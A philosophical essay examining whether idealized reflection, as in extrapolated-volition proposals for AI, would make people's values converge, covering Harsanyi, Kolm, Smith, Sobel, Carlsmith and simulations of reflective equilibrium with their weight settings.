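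Broome accepts that people have preferences about the causes of their preferences. Ivan might wish he had grown up in Paul's home, but he would be judging that home by the values he has now. Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, even on a British academic's terms, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He recognises that he wouldn't value knowledge in the same way if he were a financial adviser, but he values it now, and he expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference.

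### An argument from well-being

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first in Harsanyi's 1977 book, and thinks the economist Kenneth Arrow used it too. The argument is that if Ivan took on all of Paul's characteristics, nothing of Ivan would remain. That life would then be exactly as good for Ivan as it is for Paul, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines taking Paul's place. If people prefer whatever would be better for them, they must all rank such lives in the same order.

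Broome accepts this up to the last sentence. Ivan's preference can hardly make Paul's life better than a third person's, so the argument can't rely on the view that a life is better for someone because that person prefers it. The alternative is that people tend to prefer what is better for them for reasons independent of their preferences. But people sometimes make mistakes, so the argument could show at most that rational and well-informed people agree.

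Broome doubts even that. He doesn't think he or the financial adviser is irrational or ignorant. He also doubts there is a fact about which of their lives is better, because lives contain different kinds of goods and no objective scale ranks every mixture of them. Someone who believes only happiness matters will find this less convincing, since happiness might provide such a scale. Someone could also define rationality so that rational people must agree, as Michael Smith's theory comes close to doing.

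### Kolm's fundamental preferences

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm developed a similar idea in *Justice and Equity* (1997), which first appeared in French in 1971. He takes whatever makes the members of a society differ and includes it in the options they rank. He calls the resulting ranking, which is by definition the same for all of them, their fundamental preference. He advises including only as many causes of difference as are needed to make the ranking the same for everyone, because it then contains more information about the society. He thinks the fundamental preference of all humanity captures human nature.

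Broome quotes Kolm's central passage in John Rawls's translation, where Kolm moves everything that would cause differences between people's preferences into the object of preference. Broome objects that people can't escape the influence of their upbringing by contemplating it, and calls the idea "a fantasy". In the 1997 translation, however, Kolm moves anything that would create differences in satisfaction, which makes his position much stronger.

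In a foreword to that edition, Kolm defends the second reading. He argues that a person's happiness depends on their situation and their capacity for happiness, both of which have causes. A formula that predicts happiness from all its causes would be the same for everyone, as a law of medicine might be. Broome's objection doesn't apply, because the formula predicts each person's happiness and doesn't depend on anyone's preference between the two lives. If the scores in the table measured happiness on a common scale, we could not divide Paul's by one number and Ivan's by another, and the monk really would be slightly happier.

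Kolm thinks it would be insane to deny that a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 was less happy than a surfer at Malibu, though he does not claim that we can always make such comparisons. A policy of helping the most miserable first needs little more than judgments like the one about the prisoner and the surfer. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, formalizes a similarly modest view as an ordering of people's mental and physical states that leaves some pairs unranked.

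This is probably the best defence of Harsanyi as well. He describes differences in taste as differences in people's ability to derive satisfaction from what they have, and Greaves and Lederman agree that he sometimes seems to have felt satisfaction in mind. But on this reading, the agreement is about a fact. Paul and Ivan could both accept that monks are happier, and Ivan could still prefer the athlete's life because he cares more about winning races than being happy. They would have to agree on what to want only if everyone ranked lives by happiness alone, which is a substantial claim about people's values.

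### Extended preferences without full agreement

Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman keep the idea of extended preferences but reject the claim that everyone shares them. They first defend the idea against the worry that it makes no sense, since Ivan can't literally be Paul and it is unclear what preferring to be Paul would mean.

Their answer draws on a case from the philosopher John Perry, who knows that somebody in a supermarket is spilling sugar before he realises that he is doing it himself. When he realises this, he learns something about his own place in the world, beyond the facts about what each shopper is doing. Preferences can also concern one's place in the world. People can even prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person may prefer to be well, so Ivan can have a preference about being Paul without forgetting who he is.

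Greaves and Lederman side with Broome on the causal argument. They grant, for the sake of argument, that causes fully determine preferences, but see no reason why listing those causes in the options should remove the differences in preference. They also don't think full information and rationality would remove these differences, provided neither is defined to include a view about which lives are better.

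A theory that bases well-being on extended preferences then has to combine rankings that conflict. Greaves and Lederman show how two modest rules can collide. One is to respect each person's preferences about their own life, and the other is to follow any preference that everyone shares. Suppose Paul and Ivan each want to live in their own way, but both think that a calm temperament improves an athlete's life and a restless one improves a monk's. The rules then give four results:

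- Paul is better off as a monk than as an athlete, because he prefers it.
- Paul as an athlete is better off than Ivan as an athlete, because both men would rather be Paul in that role.
- Ivan is better off as an athlete than as a monk, because he prefers it.
- Ivan as a monk is better off than Paul as a monk, because both men would rather be Ivan in that role.

Together these put Paul as a monk above Paul as a monk. The obvious remedy is to require everyone to accept Paul's ranking of Paul's possible lives and Ivan's ranking of Ivan's. Harsanyi adopted such a rule, which Greaves and Lederman call the principle of acceptance. It requires less than full agreement, but it still rules out some disagreements in advance. For example, Paul could no longer think Ivan would be better off in the monastery.

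Greaves and Lederman argue that the programme must override people's preferences about their own lives, leave a great many lives incomparable, or make the link between preference and well-being implausibly indirect. They advise people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences to find another way to compare well-being between people. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, they consider how the theory could still combine conflicting rankings, and recommend giving up the rule that the order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. The combined order of the monk's and athlete's lives could then depend on how people rank some third life.

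### Redescribed options in an extrapolation

An extrapolation procedure could repeat Harsanyi's mistake while trying to imagine better-informed people. Suppose an extrapolator is working out which of the two lives Paul and Ivan would each want if they fully understood both. It might assume that anyone who fully understands the monk's life sees it as the monk does, and anyone who fully understands the athlete's life sees it as the athlete does. It would then use the last row of the table and report that both men prefer the monk's life. It would report the same for a town full of people like Ivan, who all want the athlete's life. Defining the options this way guarantees unanimity, whatever people's values are.

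Learning what a monk's life is like might change Ivan's mind, but he could also come to understand perfectly why the monk loves silence without loving it himself. The extrapolator therefore needs evidence about how Ivan responds to such knowledge, which a fuller description of the monk can't provide.

Giving people a shared history, as CEV partly does, is different because it changes the people who do the ranking. If Paul and Ivan had exactly the same formative causes, they would agree, as step 2 of Harsanyi's argument implies, but which life they preferred would depend on their shared history. If their upbringing led both men to put a weight of 0.55 on contemplation, they would prefer the monk's life by 5.3 to 4.7, while a weight of 0.45 would reverse the scores.

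## Michael Smith's fully rational agents and agreement by definition

Harsanyi looked for agreement in how the options are described, but it can also come from how the person choosing is described. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational agents would want the same things. If he was right, an extrapolator that made people fully rational would find agreement however much they differed at the start. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith conceded that his argument for this agreement had failed, and proposed a different one.

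### What full rationality requires

Smith started from an account of rational deliberation by Bernard Williams and added to it. David Sobel, in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), sets out the resulting conditions:

- The agent has no false beliefs.
- The agent has all relevant true beliefs.
- The agent deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly, choosing effective means, and working out what a general aim amounts to, such as what would make an evening entertaining.
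- The agent is not depressed, apathetic or in some similarly debilitating state.
- The agent wants their desires as a whole to be coherent and justified.

The last two are Smith's additions, and the last matters most here. A woman might want to help a flooded neighbour, a sick cousin and a friend in debt. A general desire that people in need get help would unify these desires and justify each one. Once she has it, she may want to help strangers too, and a wish to see a particular debtor suffer will seem at odds with her other desires. Philosophers call this kind of mutual adjustment between particular judgments and general principles reflective equilibrium. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects that rational deliberation doesn't require anyone to justify their desires systematically.

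The fully rational self is an adviser, and the actual person need not imitate it. In one of Smith's examples, a man who cares only about pleasure and pain would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. His rational self would eat the apple, but the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. If that pain is bad enough, his rational self would want him to have the chocolate.

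So far, different people's advisers could want different things. Smith thought this would make reasons arbitrary, since they would depend on whatever desires a person happened to start with. He therefore added that there are no reasons for action unless all fully rational agents converge in their desires. The requirement covers every possible agent, because even universal agreement among actual people might be an accident. If only actual people had to agree, the existence of reasons would depend on who happened to exist, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters", as Sobel puts it.

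This requirement does not by itself guarantee agreement. An extrapolator that followed it would work out each person's rational desires separately, and if they differed, it would have to report that nobody had reason to do anything. Yudkowsky's rules similarly allow that humanity may want nothing coherent. Agreement becomes true by definition if the extrapolator treats it as a mark of rationality, because it then counts any disagreement as proof that the person has not finished reasoning.

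### Unified desires need not be shared

The demand for unity concerns only how one person's desires fit together, so it gives no direct reason to expect different people to end up with the same desires.

Becoming more coherent can even create disagreement. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who holds three convictions that conflict. He thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to drop one, he would drop the third, but a friend who shares all three might drop the second. Both would then be more coherent, but they would no longer agree, because she would think he should donate his suit money and he wouldn't.

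Most people have more than one such conflict. Ten independent conflicts with two solutions each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, consistent sets of values. Even if 90% of people would resolve each conflict the same way, two people picked at random would have an 82% chance of agreeing on any one conflict (0.9² + 0.1²) and about a 14% chance of agreeing on all ten (0.82¹⁰). These numbers are invented, but they show how far a strong shared tendency can fall short of the full convergence Smith needed.

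Smith agrees that general, coherent and unified desires can still be idiosyncratic. In 1994 he expected people's desires to converge through moral argument. As people argue about what is desirable, their beliefs change, and a coherent person's desires change to match. He thought this would lead people to agree as religious influence declined and critical thinking improved. On this account, unity turns agreement in beliefs into agreement in desires, but something else has to produce the agreement in beliefs.

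### What would count as convergence

Sobel points out that agreement is easy to guarantee if we count people as having deliberated properly only when they reach certain approved conclusions. Smith's claim is interesting because he instead describes a procedure and predicts that it will lead to agreement.

The prediction depends on what counts as agreement. Two people, A and B, may both want A to have the larger slice of cake, or each may want it for themselves. Smith means the second kind of agreement, in which each person's desire has the same content from their own point of view. If all rational agents wanted only their own pleasure, they would converge in his sense and still fight over the cake. So convergence in Smith's sense would not be enough for coherence in Yudkowsky's sense.

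Agreement also depends on how precisely one describes what people want. Sobel contrasts wanting to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud with wanting to hear music. Perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life, but that agreement settles very little. Someone who can make the description vaguer whenever a disagreement appears can always find agreement. The designers of an extrapolator could do the same by reporting that everyone wants "flourishing" and letting the AI decide what flourishing is.

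Smith counts a person's tastes among their circumstances, so fully rational agents can converge even though reasoning won't make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith prefers beer, but he can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. Harsanyi similarly includes tastes in the options, but Smith, unlike Harsanyi, leaves open whether people who consider the same circumstances will agree.

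Sobel thinks this works well for tastes but not for ideals. He takes the distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, and who opposes cruelty even in the imagined case where he wants to be cruel. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals, including personal ones. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they have stopped caring about fashion, but don't think others are irrational for feeling differently.

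Sobel also doubts that reasons depend on convergence at all. If even one rational agent had different desires, Smith's 1994 theory would imply that nobody has a reason to avoid pain or to choose a flavour they like over one that disgusts them. Smith has since given up this part of the theory and now accepts that reasons outside morality can depend on what a person happens to want.

### Coherent people with terrible or strange aims

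Because Smith's claim covers all possible agents, a single fully rational dissenter would refute it. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, offers a candidate, the ideally coherent Caligula. This version of the cruel Roman emperor wants other people to suffer, and his aims and beliefs fit together perfectly. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and that knowledge is part of the appeal. Carlsmith's essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes an AI, Clippy, that would keep maximizing paperclips even after exhaustive reflection and with an ideal understanding of all the non-moral facts.

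Derek Parfit gives the stranger example of a man with future Tuesday indifference, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that such a man could be making no mistake. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of her view, explains that she separates two readings of the case. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. In the other, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday and never has cause for regret. His attitudes are then consistent over time, which makes it much harder to say where he has gone wrong.

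Describing such people doesn't prove that they are possible. A critic can insist that Caligula must have overlooked something, perhaps because anyone who vividly imagined his victims' pain would stop wanting it. That may be true of most cruel people, whose cruelty depends on not thinking about their victims' pain. But the critic has to say what Caligula overlooked, and can't answer "that suffering is bad", because that is the conclusion in dispute.

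The examples are also weak evidence about how real people would turn out, since there may be few or no coherent Caligulas. CEV requires agreement only among humans, who might agree because they share an evolutionary history. The examples are useful for testing an extrapolator. If it turns Caligula into a kind man, its designers should be able to identify the fact he learned or the inconsistency he resolved. If they can find only a rule that rational people are kind, then that rule produced the change.

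### Why choose one idealization over another

*Why idealize?* (David Enoch, 2005) challenges every theory that makes value depend on the responses of an improved self. These theories rarely count all of our actual responses, so their defenders need to explain why they count some and set aside the rest. Enoch repeats the observation that they rarely count all of them in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later reply to Sobel.

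Ordinary cases have a natural explanation. To find out the time, we trust someone with good eyesight and a working clock over someone guessing in the dark, because the first person is more likely to be right. But that explanation assumes that there is a correct time whatever anyone thinks. On the theories Enoch has in mind, value is different, because the improved self's response is what makes something valuable. Defenders of these theories therefore can't choose the improvements for their accuracy.

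Improvements that correct mistakes about means, like Fred's guess about the diamond, are easy to defend without such a truth. Carlsmith argues that idealizers usually also want to settle conflicts within a person, such as those between what someone wants and what they want to want.

He considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to find one that is best for everybody, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, but it leaves open how to weigh intuitions against simple principles, and choosing the weights requires a value judgment. The second is to use the procedure the person already endorses, but people may be undecided about procedures too, or may endorse one that would lock in their present errors. The third is to use the procedure their idealized self would endorse, which is circular. It is also too easy for a bad procedure to pass this test.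 A procedure that brainwashed people into maximizing paperclips could leave them grateful for it.

One of his examples shows how the choice could create unanimity. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If full information includes the experience of reading it, a population of committed altruists might end up agreeing that only their own interests matter, but they might remain altruists if the procedure leaves the novel out. They would be unanimous either way, and those who had read the novel would say it had helped them see the truth.

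Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures might lead to similar results. Even if they don't, their results may agree to a limited extent, since few of anyone's idealized selves are likely to want to eat as many bricks as possible. It is reasonable to hope for such agreement, but running a single procedure on many people can't confirm it.

### The realist reply

Moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, can answer much of this. Two classes of children adding up the same long column of figures may start with very different guesses and all reach the same total. Nobody would conclude that the method of addition had biased them, and a method that preserved their initial guesses would be useless. If moral questions have correct answers that good reasoning can find, then a good extrapolator should also give the same answer for different populations.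 Agreement would then be a sign of success, though it earlier looked like a warning sign of spurious coherence.

Realists can also explain how Caligula could be consistent and still be wrong, since consistency may be necessary for good reasoning without being sufficient. A person might have perfectly consistent beliefs and expect the future to be the opposite of the past, and scientists would not take his consistency as evidence against physics. Enoch's challenge does not threaten realists either, because they can favour calm, well-informed reflection as more likely to reach the right answer, just as a working clock is more likely to show the right time.

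In 1994 Smith offered some evidence for optimism about moral agreement. Moral arguments often persuade people, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on "a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", which people can discover by reasoning alone. He pointed out that argument had helped to end moral disputes that once seemed permanent, and that poor reasoning clearly explains some of those that remain. He also cited Parfit's remark that ethics without religion is very young, so we can't yet predict whether, as in mathematics, everyone will come to agree.

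Sobel replies that much past agreement had other causes. Many of the winning arguments were factually or logically poor, and some were addressed to people in no position to object. Others persuaded people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, or succeeded because of who was making them. He asks for cases of radically different cultures coming to agree because of facts and logic. Parfit's remark also counts against Smith, because if religion shaped most earlier moral argument, the agreement it produced is weak evidence about what secular argument would produce.

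This weakens the historical case for convergence but doesn't affect the realist's main point. Reasoners could all agree because they found the same truth or because a rule gave them all the same answer. To tell which, we have to ask whether anyone can state and defend the procedure's conditions on reasoners without appealing to the conclusion they are supposed to agree on.

Arithmetic passes this test easily, because a teacher can state the rules of addition without mentioning the disputed total and can check them on small sums by counting pebbles. If the teacher instead defined a competent pupil as one who gets 4,217, all competent pupils would agree on that answer even if it were wrong.

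Smith now thinks his 1994 argument failed this kind of test. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks right actions follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Smith can't say which of them is an ideal reasoner without knowing whose premises deserve belief. He can't choose the one whose premises lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that there is such a truth.

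In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says he never showed how to identify either without presupposing which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. An extrapolator that classed stubborn dissent as arrogance would remove the dissenters and then report that every ideal reasoner agreed.

A realist might do better to borrow standards of reasoning from subjects where we can check the answers. Carlsmith asks why a standard that works in physics, such as a preference for simple theories, should also work for values. It is hard to see why it should if there are no independent truths about value. The suggestion is promising if such truths exist, but someone would still have to show that moral truths are simple in the relevant way.

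A conclusion that fails the test can still be true. Someone who defines rational people as opposing torture may be right that torture is wrong, but the agreement of everyone who fits that definition adds nothing to the case against torture. A lack of agreement wouldn't refute moral realism either, since, as Smith accepts, some versions of it don't require ideal reasoners to converge.

### Smith's new definition

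In his current argument, Smith openly includes agreement in the definition of an ideal agent and tries to justify including it. He starts from the idea that agents can be better or worse at being agents, just as parasites can be better or worse at living off their hosts. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, in a wide range of circumstances. They may fail to do this if their desires change, so that what they do now frustrates what they will want later, or if other agents get in their way.

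Both dangers shrink if every ideal agent wants everyone to have the capacities needed to pursue their aims, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. If one of these desires lapses, self-control can make up for it, because the agent still recognises the reason to act. Smith concludes that we should prefer a conception of ideal agents that includes both desires, since it makes the agents' success more secure without assuming anything beyond the natural world. All possible ideal agents then converge on helping and not interfering, because having these desires is part of what makes them ideal.

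This does better than the 1994 argument because Smith can explain what reliability is without first saying that cruelty is wrong. It also gives him an objection to the version of the Tuesday man whose earlier self sabotages his later one. The version who never regrets anything is harder to fault on these grounds. Caligula can reply that, although he would be safer if other people wanted not to interfere with him, this gives him no reason to want not to interfere with them. He can add that being an excellent specimen of a kind is not obviously worth wanting, as the parasite shows. Smith says that he has compared his conception with only one rival and has not shown that it is the best.

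The agreement he now defends is also much narrower. Ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, but beyond that they may live very differently, depending on the desires they happen to have. The weight of each of these reasons remains vague, and Smith expects people to settle much of it by agreeing on social rules. His argument would not support an extrapolator's report of unanimity on the details of a future society.

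Even a successful argument of this kind would only show what people have reason to do, which may differ from their extrapolated volitions. Someone who wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, would want an extrapolator to correct their moral mistakes, so their extrapolated volition may match the moral truth. Caligula has no such wish, and an extrapolator that attributed Smith's two desires to him might be right about morality, but it would be wrong about what he would want if he knew more and thought longer.

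## Computer models of reflective equilibrium and the effect of their settings

Smith's two philosophers both reached reflective equilibrium and still disagreed. Since the early 2020s, philosophers have tried to learn how often this happens by simulating reasoners and recording the positions they reach. In some of these models the reasoners agree more at the end than at the start, but the size of the increase depends on numbers the programmers choose.

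In *Reflective equilibrium* (2025), Brun, Betz and Beisbart describe a process of mutual adjustment that leads to reflective equilibrium and begins when a person tries to capture her views on a topic in a theory or a few principles. Someone might believe that doctors must never lie, and also that a doctor did right to tell a frightened child that an injection wouldn't hurt. To resolve the conflict, she can qualify the principle or change her mind about the doctor. Nelson Goodman proposed the idea for rules of logic, and John Rawls named it and popularized it in ethics.

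### Commitments, theories and a score

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer program. A topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict indirectly, as when she accepts two premises and denies what follows from them. A theory is a consistent set of principles chosen from the same list of sentences, and its content is everything that follows from them.

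The program gives each combination of commitments C and theory T a score, which also depends on the person's initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1. Each of the three measures has a maximum of 1, and N is the number of sentences in the topic, not counting negations.

- **Account (A)** is how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1 point, and each implication that the person doesn't accept costs 0.3. A is 1 − (points/N)².
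- **System (S)** rewards theories with few principles. It is 1 − (p/c)², where p is the number of principles minus one and c is the number of sentences in the content.
- **Faithfulness (F)** is how much of the starting point survives. Each initial commitment that the person drops or reverses costs 1 point, while new commitments cost nothing. F is 1 − (points/N)².

In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for system and 0.10 for faithfulness.

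The program first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed, picks the commitments with the highest score, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, it chooses one at random. The score never falls, and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops. It may stop before reaching the best combination, because no step changes both at once. A full equilibrium is a combination that has the highest possible score and whose theory implies all the person's commitments and nothing else.

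The main example has two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgments, a to e. P implies a, b and c and rules out d, while Q implies c, d and e and rules out b. A person who starts with a, b and c ends up with P as her only principle and accepts everything that follows from it. Someone who starts with a, b, c and Q gives up Q and ends up with the same views. Someone who starts with a, b, c, e and the denial of d gives up e and also ends up with those views.

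A person who starts with all five judgments could go either way. Suppose chance takes her towards Q. Her first theory consists of Q and, as a separate principle, a. Keeping a in the theory lowers her score on system by 1/49, and removing it lowers her score on account by 1/49. System has the larger published weight, so she removes it. She then gives up the judgment a too, but only because this raises her total score by about 0.001. By the same formulas, she would have kept the judgment if the weight on faithfulness had been 0.12 and the weight on system 0.53. Beisbart and colleagues report that their results hold for a range of weights around the published ones, but in this case the published weights are close to the edge of that range.

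### Two theories and two sets of weights

If someone used this program to work out what people would think after reflection, it would be an extrapolator, and its weights would be idealization assumptions. A simplified example with invented scores shows how the weights can affect the result.

Mara starts at theory 2, while her neighbours start at theory 1. Each theory perfectly matches the commitments that go with it, so both score 1 on account. Theory 1 scores 0.9 on system and theory 2 scores 0.5. For Mara, staying at theory 2 scores 1 on faithfulness and moving to theory 1 scores 0.2.

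| Weights (account, system, faithfulness) | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.725 | Mara joins her neighbours |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.655 | 0.875 | The disagreement remains |

Moving to Theory 1 raises her score on system by 0.4 and lowers her score on faithfulness by 0.8, so she moves whenever system has more than twice the weight of faithfulness. In the published weights, system has five and a half times the weight of faithfulness.

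Under the model's formula, a faithfulness score of 0.2 means that Mara has dropped or reversed her position on about 89% of the sentences. With the published weights, this drastic change lowers her total score by only 0.08. A town of people like Mara would also end up at theory 1, though none of them started there.

### How far agreement rises

Later simulations from the same research project measured agreement between people, which Beisbart and colleagues had not done. They used 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven sentences, each with two random sets of initial commitments. The sentences had logical relations but no meaning. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for system and 0.10 for faithfulness, with the 2021 values for account and system swapped. The project chose these weights after searching for ones that lead to full equilibria, and the results include only simulated people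 who reached a full equilibrium.

Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those led to exactly one. In 2,444 networks, both people had exactly one full equilibrium. They reached the same one in 648 of these networks, or 27%, and different ones in the other 73%.

Compatibility is a weaker kind of agreement, in which both people's commitments could be true together. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7% to 31%, and the average similarity of the two people's commitments from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In these cases, any theory that covered both people's views was so unsystematic that each person chose a more systematic one, and the two chosen theories conflicted.

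The rise in compatibility overstates how far people moved towards each other. Someone whose own commitments conflict counts as incompatible with everybody, and randomly chosen commitments often conflict. Reflection makes each person consistent, so it can make an incompatible pair compatible even if neither moves closer to the other.

The project also tried every possible starting point, 2,186 for each of 30 networks. In a typical network, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, with only 22 different sets of commitments among those equilibria. But in every network, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in another.

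The project then repeated both experiments with other weights.

| Weights (account, system, faithfulness) | Pairs reaching the same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, before and after | Typical number of different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
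| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

Two people were more than twice as likely to reach the same equilibrium with the 2021 weights in the top row as with the weights in the bottom row. Changing the weights also changes who reaches a full equilibrium, so the rows don't cover exactly the same people, and the share of pairs that were compatible at the start varies.

According to the project, agreement rises because the demand for system rules out most theories, which leaves people fewer ways to differ. The table only partly fits this explanation, because the second row has a low weight on system but more identical equilibria than the third. The three rows with the lowest weight on faithfulness have the most identical equilibria, so part of the effect probably comes from letting people move far from where they started. Because the weights must add up to 1, five settings are too few to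 separate the two influences.

### Several best answers for one person

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model. Two square the penalties, as the original does, and two don't. Within each pair, one version considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, and the other considers only small changes. The results depended so much on the weights, the number of sentences and other details that they drew no general conclusion about which version performs best.

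Simulated people often failed to find the best position by their own scoring rule. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* reported a 95% success rate from random starting points in its example network. The 2024 tests covered many networks and weights. *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, a chapter of the report, gives success rates for those tests from 76% for the original version down to 33% for the version that squares the penalties but makes only small changes.

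There may also be several best positions. According to another chapter, *General Ensemble Properties*, 58% of the set-ups had more than one combination with the highest possible score. In the versions that don't square the penalties, most weights gave between one and three such combinations. But weights of 0.2 for account, 0.6 for system and 0.2 for faithfulness gave an average of 32 per starting point. The version that considers every option at each step reached only about eight end points per starting point with these weights, even when the researchers followed every possible tie-break.

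In Yudkowsky's terms, such a person has wide spread, and an extrapolator that ran the program only once would hide it. How the program breaks ties also affects agreement between people. If a hundred people all start with judgments a to e from the earlier example and the program breaks ties at random, about half of them will end up with P and half with Q. If it always takes the first option in alphabetical order, all hundred will end up with P. An AI given only these results would find unanimous support for P, even though P had no advantage over Q.

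### Reasoners who take one case at a time

A rival model produced much less agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten reasoners who meet cases one by one, as philosophers do when someone thinks up a new thought experiment. Each case is a combination of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features in which a case can differ from the central one and still be covered.

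Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the reasoner can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the rules so that every reasoner eventually reaches an equilibrium.

There are 128 possible equilibria, excluding the trivial ones that accept or reject everything. When the ten reasoners started from different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. They came much closer to agreement when they shared a starting principle, an order of cases, a way of handling conflicts and a view of which features matter most. Even then, agreement was not guaranteed, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

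More intuitions led to more disagreement, since each conflict gave the reasoners another chance to diverge. With few intuitions, they mostly sorted cases by the principle the programmers had given them all at the start, which accounted for much of their agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter make the related point that people who converge may have made similar choices in applying the method, so their agreement may reveal little about the subject.

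These reasoners get no reward for a systematic theory, which may be one reason they agree less than those in the Beisbart model. But the models differ in many other ways, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing them directly. In their model, for example, a reasoner can never reverse her verdict on a case.

### From simulated to real reflection

In the paired simulations, both people apply the same formula with the same weights, choose from the same sentences and accept the same arguments. Real people disagree about all of these. For example, two people may agree that killing is wrong but disagree about whether that principle forbids switching off a life-support machine. But the Beisbart model assumes that everyone already knows what each principle implies.

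The simulated agents learn no new facts and don't talk to each other, so all the extra agreement comes from logic, the scoring formula and the way the program searches and breaks ties. The simulations are good evidence about extrapolators because they show that a procedure can raise agreement substantially without correcting any factual mistakes. They also show that a shared formula doesn't guarantee unanimity, since most pairs ended with different positions under all five sets of weights.

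These simulations are poor evidence about how often real people would agree. Random commitments in random networks don't resemble the views of people who share a language, a history and many of the same worries. Real people might start much closer together than the simulated pairs. But a real debate can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which gives people far more ways to differ than a network of seven sentences does.

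Conversation could increase agreement too. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that reasoners who shared information would converge faster and more reliably. One of their examples is a teacher who tells students which verdict on a thought experiment most people accept. The students may agree because they understand the case better, or because they have learned which answer is expected of them.

### Is valuing system part of reasoning well?

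Defenders of the model can argue that the weight on system isn't arbitrary, because wanting one's views to form a system is part of reasoning well. If account had all the weight, a person with consistent commitments could adopt the whole list as her theory and get a perfect score after adding only what those commitments already implied. But a list of a hundred verdicts gives no guidance on the next case unless something connects them. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

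The argument gives a good reason to value system, but it doesn't determine how much weight system should have. Both sets of weights in Mara's example give it some weight, and she changes her mind under only one of them. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method itself requires particular weights, the right weights depend on the topic, or each reasoner may choose their own, but they don't decide. If reasoners may choose, an extrapolator would have to find out what weights each person would use, because using the same weights for everyone would be wrong for many people.

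The model's measure of systematicity gives the maximum score to any theory with a single principle, even one that implies nothing beyond that principle. Freivogel and Cacean acknowledge shortcomings in the measure and discuss alternatives.

Suppose one person bases ethics on the single principle of maximizing well-being, and another thinks kindness, honesty and fairness are three separate demands. If each theory has ten sentences in its content, the first scores 1 on system and the second 0.96. With the 2021 weights, this difference gives the first theory a 0.022-point advantage. Dropping or reversing one's initial commitments on 47% of the sentences lowers the score by the same amount. If the two theories did equally well on account, the second person would therefore give up nearly half of her original views on the topic to have one principle instead of three.

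That might be an improvement, but the two people disagree partly about whether ethics rests on one principle or several. A high weight on system favours one side of that dispute, as Smith's demand for unified desires might. The resulting agreement is real if the second person, reasoning by her own standards, would accept such a trade. If she would think tidiness a poor reason to give up so much, the extrapolator has replaced her standards with the programmers'.

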